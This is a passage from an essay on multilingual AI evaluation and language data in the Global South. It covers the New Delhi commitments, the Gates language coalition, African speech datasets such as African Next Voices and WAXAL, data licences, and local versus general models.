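| Total | | 190,000 |

That is roughly $2,200 at 2025 exchange rates, or $110,000 for 50 languages. A company that spends billions on computing can therefore afford the payments to workers. The figure excludes the interviews, training, management and medical checks, which probably cost more and take longer to arrange.

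Whether the pay is fair depends on how long the work takes. A worker who rates an answer in five minutes earns 240 rupees an hour, but one who needs 15 minutes to read a long medical answer carefully earns 80. Paying by the task therefore rewards rushing, which also makes the ratings worse. Researchers could time a sample of the work and set the rate to guarantee a minimum hourly wage.

Keeping questions private guards against leaks, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in the Icelandic tests. A compromise is to publish some questions and withhold the rest, as Hupkes and Bogoychev did with *MultiLoKo*. The Frontier Model Forum recommends disclosing the method and overall results of sensitive tests while keeping the questions secret, and replacing questions regularly. Local tests need regular updates even if nothing leaks, because laws, welfare schemes and the drugs in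 a clinic change.

Someone also has to hold the secret questions, preferably not a company whose models are being tested. OpenAI runs IndQA and scores its own models on it. IndicParam, another Indian test, covers a model from the Indian developer BharatGen, which has ties to some of the test's creators. Neither test is necessarily biased, but other developers would have more reason to trust the results if an independent body held the questions.

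### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026 several leading developers promised to help build such tests. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February at the India AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. One commitment concerns publishing data on how people use AI. The other is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

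According to *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, the second commitment asks companies to help make AI work well "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Companies will work with governments and local groups to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, while keeping "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". As IANS describes it, the commitment sets no minimum score or number of languages, so a company could meet it by helping to build one benchmark, even if its models scored poorly on it.

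The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names 11 participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. It names no Chinese company, although many people outside the West use Chinese open-weight models.

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7. The Asia Group says companies should publish the data on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no deadline for the language tests. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the existence of any commitments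 "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

Much of the relevant work began before the companies signed. OpenAI had released IndQA three months earlier, and the Samiksha pilot took place in mid-2025. *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026), published two days before the announcement, describes Microsoft's part in extending AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The AILuminate pilot has 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean, and its developers are writing them from scratch instead of translating English ones. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was working with Karya and others on tests of tasks in areas such as farming and law, and that it intended to make the tests public.

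Since February, Microsoft researchers have published their audit of multilingual benchmarks, and Anthropic has published its study of Claude's values in 20 languages. The Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its July guidance on testing for weapons and cyber risks. This work is useful, but it doesn't let a Tamil speaker compare the signatories' models on the same test originally written in Tamil.

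### Must anyone act on the results?

Better tests change nothing if developers can ignore the results. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the New Delhi commitments but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. They want researchers independent of the companies to run tests. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities that helped what has improved and by how much.

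Developers' publications so far give the critics some support. In the 23 model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, native tests such as AfroBench and MILU rarely appeared, and only four releases reported any multilingual safety testing. Developers may have used such tests privately, but outsiders cannot know whether they did.

Evidence that a native test changed a released model is thin. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on IndQA, but most of the models in that comparison came out before the test did, so IndQA cannot have caused their improvement. Sitaram says that her recent research has gone into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that supports 52 languages, but she does not specify which findings were used or what they changed. Anthropic says that it set out in 2025 to narrow the gap between English and Indian languages, and that better training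 data in ten of them improved its models, but its announcement includes no scores from before and after. The announcement does suggest that knowing about a gap can lead a company to work on it.

*Gender Shades* is a much clearer example of a test having an effect without compulsion, since Microsoft acted on the published results though nobody forced it to. But the companies left out of the first audit had large gaps in the second, which suggests that publicity mainly influences the companies named in the results.

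Customers can also put pressure on developers. In an article for the Global Center on AI Governance, the AI researcher Brian Gillo argues that governments and development agencies should ask for proof that a system works in conditions like their own before they buy it. For example, a ministry choosing software to detect struggling crops would ask whether anyone had tested it where weather stations are scarce, and whether it had improved field officers' decisions. The trial of AI Consult in Nairobi was this kind of test because it tracked patients' outcomes as well as the model's output.

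Gillo also imagines a loan officer in rural Kenya who overrules a credit score because the software has marked down a reliable farmer for having no formal title to his land. A lender could record every such decision and later check whether the borrower repaid. If officers were usually right to overrule the software for farmers without title deeds, the lender would have found a fault that a general benchmark might miss. It could then make the supplier's payment depend on fixing that fault. A small cooperative may have little bargaining power, but several could pool their records and negotiate together.

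## New language data, local models and who controls them

A good test can show that a model fails in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, but fixing the model usually takes recordings and text from Dholuo speakers. For those who see bias as a system defect, collecting this data is the obvious remedy. Critics who write about data colonialism see a risk that companies will once again acquire something valuable from people who get little in return. Which description fits depends on the terms of collection and on what happens to the data afterwards.

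### A promise to 3.4 billion people

In September 2026, 60 organisations announced that they want AI to work in speech and writing by 2031 for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages it now serves poorly (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). They plan to build a shared store of openly licensed language data, create tests that track progress, and turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use. They also plan to reach people safely, which includes protecting privacy, consent and communities' control over their data.

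The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with much smaller groups such as Masakhane and the South African company Lelapa AI. Senegal's telecommunications ministry, the World Bank, UNICEF and a Catholic archbishop also signed. Neither Meta nor any of the main Chinese developers signed.

Unlike the New Delhi commitments, the goal has a number and a deadline. It has no budget, list of languages or standard of quality, so a speech recogniser that gets every third word wrong in Fula might count as a tool in Fula. The signatories come closest to setting a standard when they write, in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, that AI needs to "work well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them". Somebody would have to watch people attempt real tasks to check that.

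Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's promises, but that the coalition is still working out its governance. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Anthropic now reports scores in Yoruba close to its English ones, but Yoruba is evidently not typical of African languages.

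The foundation does not explain the figure of 3.4 billion, but it equals the number of speakers in the bottom four of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, which contain 2,460 languages. If the two figures describe roughly the same people, the coalition could reach 2.4 billion of them, about 70% of its goal, by covering 269 languages and ignoring the other 2,191. Counting people is reasonable when money is short, but it puts the languages with the fewest speakers last. Also reporting the number of languages covered would at least make that choice visible.

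### Who recorded the new speech data

Recent projects have concentrated on speech, partly because many people rarely write the language they speak at home. African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). The project's leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), say that the Gates Foundation provided most of the money and Meta some of it.

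*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part. Local mobilisers, often community leaders, recruited 4,677 speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. After giving consent, the speakers used a phone app to read sentences aloud, answer questions or describe pictures. More than three-quarters of the recordings are in the speakers' own words. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part, in which speakers signed consent contracts and recorded mostly at home.

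Google worked with five African organisations on WAXAL, a dataset covering 27 languages. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report in *WAXAL* that these partners led the work and kept full ownership of the data. Mozilla's Common Voice relies on volunteers to record sentences and check one another's clips. It covered 289 languages by December 2025, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025).

Meta used Common Voice, among many other sources, to train a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no such system had covered before. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta also commissioned new recordings, aiming for ten hours from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages. A second supplier checked samples in 206 languages and found wrong language labels in 20 of them.

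| Collection | Hours of speech | Languages | Payment | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 3,005 | 5 | Speakers: about $16 per validated hour | CC BY 4.0 |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | About 3,000 | 7 | Speakers: rate varies by language | CC BY 4.0 |
| WAXAL | Over 14,100, of which about 2,340 transcribed | 27 | Transcribers: well above the local average | CC BY 4.0 |
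| Common Voice | 38,932 | 289 | None; volunteers | CC0 |
| Meta's commissioned recordings | About 10 per language | Over 300 | Speakers: paid through local organisations | Open release |

CC BY lets anyone use the data for any purposes, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the creators. Under CC0, the creators give up copyright altogether, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 18 dataset release* explains.

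The Kenyan rate of $16 is for an hour of recordings that pass inspection. Wanzare and colleagues estimate that producing such an hour takes 800 to 1,000 read sentences, and that people read about 350 in an hour spent recording. At that pace, a speaker earns $5.60 to $7 an hour, before counting time lost to crashes and slow uploads. The researchers say they set all their rates above Kenya's minimum wage.

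Only a small part of the total cost went to speakers. Paying them $16 an hour for all 9,000 hours of African Next Voices would have cost $144,000, less than 7% of the $2.2 million Gates grant reported in Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*. The actual share is uncertain because rates differed between countries. Much of the other spending also stays in Africa, since transcribers, reviewers, field staff and university researchers all have to be paid.

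New speech collections can leave out the same people as old ones. In Kenya, 64% of the people recorded had been to college or university, and under 3% had only primary schooling. The app often failed on older, cheaper phones, and many people did not want to give the ID and phone numbers the project needed to pay them. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings might still transcribe an elderly farmer's speech poorly, even though farming was the largest topic.

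### What the recordings changed

The new data have greatly improved speech recognition. When Marivate and colleagues trained a version of the open model Whisper on their recordings, its word error rate fell from 223% to 13% in Setswana and from 190% to 12% in Xitsonga. The earlier rates were above 100% because Whisper's output included words that were not in the recordings.

The kind of speech mattered as well as the amount. An older South African collection consisted of people reading aloud. Marivate and colleagues trained one copy of Whisper on it and another on their own recordings, then tested each copy on both:

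| Training data | Errors on the older recordings | Errors on the new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Older collection | 14% | 71% |
| New collection | 29% | 24% |

The model had an error rate of 14% on the older collection but got most words wrong in the newer, more varied speech. A developer who had only the older collection would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Additional hours of training data eventually bring smaller gains. For isiXhosa, going from 50 to 150 hours cut the error rate from 39.6% to 26.1%, but another 100 hours lowered it only to 24.2%. Past that point, a funder might help more people by recording another dialect or language.

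Even after training on WAXAL, Whisper had an average error rate of 51% across 19 languages. In Amharic the rate was 93%, compared with 41% for Google's small Gemma 3n model trained on the same recordings. Diack and colleagues trace much of Whisper's failure to its tokenizer, which splits Amharic characters into separate bytes. More than half of its Amharic transcripts contained broken characters. Ethiopians could not have fixed this by recording more speech, because the model itself had to be redesigned.

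### When volunteers improve a product

Suppose that 1,000 volunteers each record an hour of their language and release the recordings under CC0. A foreign company trains its speech recogniser on them and sells the service to clinics in the region, which pay $1 per hour to transcribe 100,000 hours of dictation a year. If running the service costs $60,000 a year, the company makes $40,000 a year. The volunteers receive nothing, and they help to pay the clinics' bill as patients or taxpayers. Even at the Kenyan rate, paying the volunteers would have cost the company only a one-off $16,000.

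The clinics may still be much better off. If they used to pay typists $10 for each hour of dictation, they save $900,000 a year, which is far more than the company earns. The typists lose that income, but the region gains on balance, and it would have gained nothing without the volunteers.

The complaint about ownership is partly that contributors have no say in what the company does next, whether or not they end up poorer. The company can raise the price once the clinics depend on its software, drop the language, or sell the same software to a police force that listens to phone calls. An open licence offers one protection, because a local firm can train on the same recordings and charge less, but only if it can afford the computing and find customers.

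Unlike in this example, Meta openly released the speech models it built using Common Voice, so volunteers can use them without paying. It also funded a programme that helped more than 170 language communities join Common Voice. Another company could use the same recordings without releasing its models or funding such a programme.

### Four kinds of licence

Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY for their recordings so that as many people as possible could use them, but they acknowledge in the same paper that standard open licences can undermine a community's ownership and protect Indigenous knowledge poorly. They ask users not to clone the speakers' voices, and the Kenyan team forbids surveillance and exploitation. Such requests probably have little force alongside a licence that permits any use. Consent is also hard to withdraw, because nobody can remove a recording from every computer that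 has downloaded it or every model trained on it.

Several groups have written licences that keep more control:

| Licence | Who can use the data | What goes back to the community |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY and CC0 | Anyone | Whatever users choose to give |
| Nwulite Obodo | Terms differ for users in developing countries and users elsewhere | A share of the benefits; users must share adapted data within the region |
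| Esethu | Users who accept its terms, with fees for licensing | Fees pay for more data and local jobs |
| Te Hiku Media's | Projects that the broadcaster approves | Uses must benefit Māori |

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser for the Māori language. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which means the broadcaster looks after the recordings on behalf of the people in them and does not treat them as property to sell. Of the four approaches, this gives a community the most control over its own recordings. The community still cannot control the whole language, since OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on audio from the web, also supports Māori.

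Defenders of open licences reply that restrictions may keep a language out of the leading models. A developer that covers 1,600 languages cannot easily negotiate 1,600 contracts. If supporting a language would bring in $20,000 but the lawyers and fees would cost $30,000, the company will leave it out, and its speakers will control data that few people use. A language with tens of millions of speakers could bring in enough to cover those costs, so restrictive licences are riskiest for the small languages whose speakers have the most reason to want protection.

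The evidence for this reply is limited. Meta's training data included commercially licensed recordings as well as open ones, so a fee does not automatically exclude a language. Publishing a fixed price and standard terms in advance would also remove most of the cost of negotiating. Communities could let anyone test a model on a small set of their recordings and charge for the rest, so that companies would know how badly their models performed before deciding whether to pay.

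The Gates coalition has not settled this question. Its members promise to make non-proprietary data "open to every builder" and also to protect data sovereignty, but these promises conflict when a community wants to refuse a particular builder. One signatory, the Mozilla Data Collective, runs a platform where communities can share data on their own terms. The coalition could include such data in its shared store, or it could fund only collections under fully open licences. That decision will affect communities' bargaining power more than the commitment's general wording.

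### Are local models better?

Communities can also keep more control by building models themselves or by supporting a regional developer. Regional speech recognition models already compete with the best general ones. Sahara-v2 and Sarvam Audio made fewer errors than Gemini in six of the eight languages compared earlier.

Regional text models have a harder task, because answering questions takes general knowledge and reasoning as well as language. Lugha-Llama is a version of Meta's Llama with further training on African-language text. Azime and colleagues report its results on AfroBench-Lite alongside those of general models:

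| Model | English average | African average | Translation into African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugha-Llama 8B | 31.3 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 47.3 |

Gemma 2 is about the same size as Lugha-Llama and scored almost twice as high in the African languages. Part of the difference may come from the marking problems noted earlier, since Lugha-Llama scored only 22.4% on English reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25%. But Lugha-Llama also trailed Gemma 2 by 15 points in translation, which does not involve choosing between options. All of these models are now old, and the table is better evidence about one regional model than about regional models in general.

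The line between local and general models is also blurred, because some local models are built from general ones. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built recent versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, by further training open models such as Google's Gemma. It would be useful to compare any such model with the one it started from, to see what the regional training added, and with the best general model on the same questions, to see how much accuracy users give up by choosing the local one. The second comparison is difficult for Sarvam's text models because there is no common Indian benchmark.

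Accuracy is only one consideration. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, Shikwambane (2026) argues for the small models that Lelapa AI builds, which need less data and computing power and suit places with poor internet connections. Lelapa sells language software, and the article gives no scores comparing Lelapa's models with general ones. The argument about connections is still sound, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model in a distant data centre answers 90% of a nurse's questions correctly, and a smaller one on the clinic's own computer answers 85% correctly.

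| Share of time the internet works | Right answers per 100 questions, distant model | Right answers per 100 questions, local model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 85 |
| 95% | 85.5 | 85 |
| 80% | 72 | 85 |

The local model gives more right answers than the distant one once the connection fails more than about 6% of the time. It also gives more wrong answers, because the distant model gives no answer when the connection is down. When the internet works 80% of the time, the local model gives 15 wrong answers per 100 questions and the distant model gives 8. For a question about a drug dose, no answer may be safer than a wrong one. A clinic could install both and use the local model only for simple tasks such as dictation.

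The supplier of a remote model charges for each use, while a local model requires a computer, electricity and someone to maintain it, however rarely people use it. A busy hospital can spread those costs over many patients, but a small clinic may not be able to. The hospital would also have a model that no supplier could withdraw or make more expensive, and patients' records would not need to leave the building. A general model with open weights offers the same advantages when run locally, so these are arguments for running a model locally more than for training one from scratch.

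Local ownership does not guarantee that the people who contributed data have any control. Start-ups in Johannesburg or Bengaluru answer to their investors, and governments control national models. Barker (October 2026) reported in *Africa's AI challenge* that Togo had asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in local languages. Such models could bring public services to people who do not speak French, but they could also help officials monitor what those people say. The citizens who recorded their voices would need legal rights to prevent that.

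### How to tell whether communities gained

Hours of audio and falling error rates show that a collection was useful to developers, but not whether anyone in the community got better medical advice, a higher price for a crop or a steady job. Wanzare and colleagues report what they paid people, but a single payment of about $16 is a small benefit.

General models are improving anyway, so comparing voice services in a language before and after its speech is recorded would exaggerate the effect of the recordings. A funder that planned to record 20 similar languages over several years could draw lots to decide which ten to record first. After two years, researchers would test the same voice services in all 20 languages and check how many people used them, what they paid and whether they completed their tasks. If the results were no better in the first ten languages than in the others, the recordings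 would have made little difference. The researchers would also have to look for harm, such as fraud with cloned voices.

Software that works well doesn't show that its contributors have control over it, so each project could also publish which uses its contributors objected to and what the developers did about them. If contributors never managed to stop or change anything, the project would be "community-owned" in name only.

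Researchers could also test the dispute over licences by matching languages with similar numbers of speakers and amounts of data, some under open licences and some under restrictive ones, and following them for five years. If the restricted languages ended up with fewer and worse products and little income from fees, the defenders of openness would be right. If the restricted languages had products of similar quality, and the fees had paid for more recordings and local jobs, communities would have good reason to stop giving their data away.
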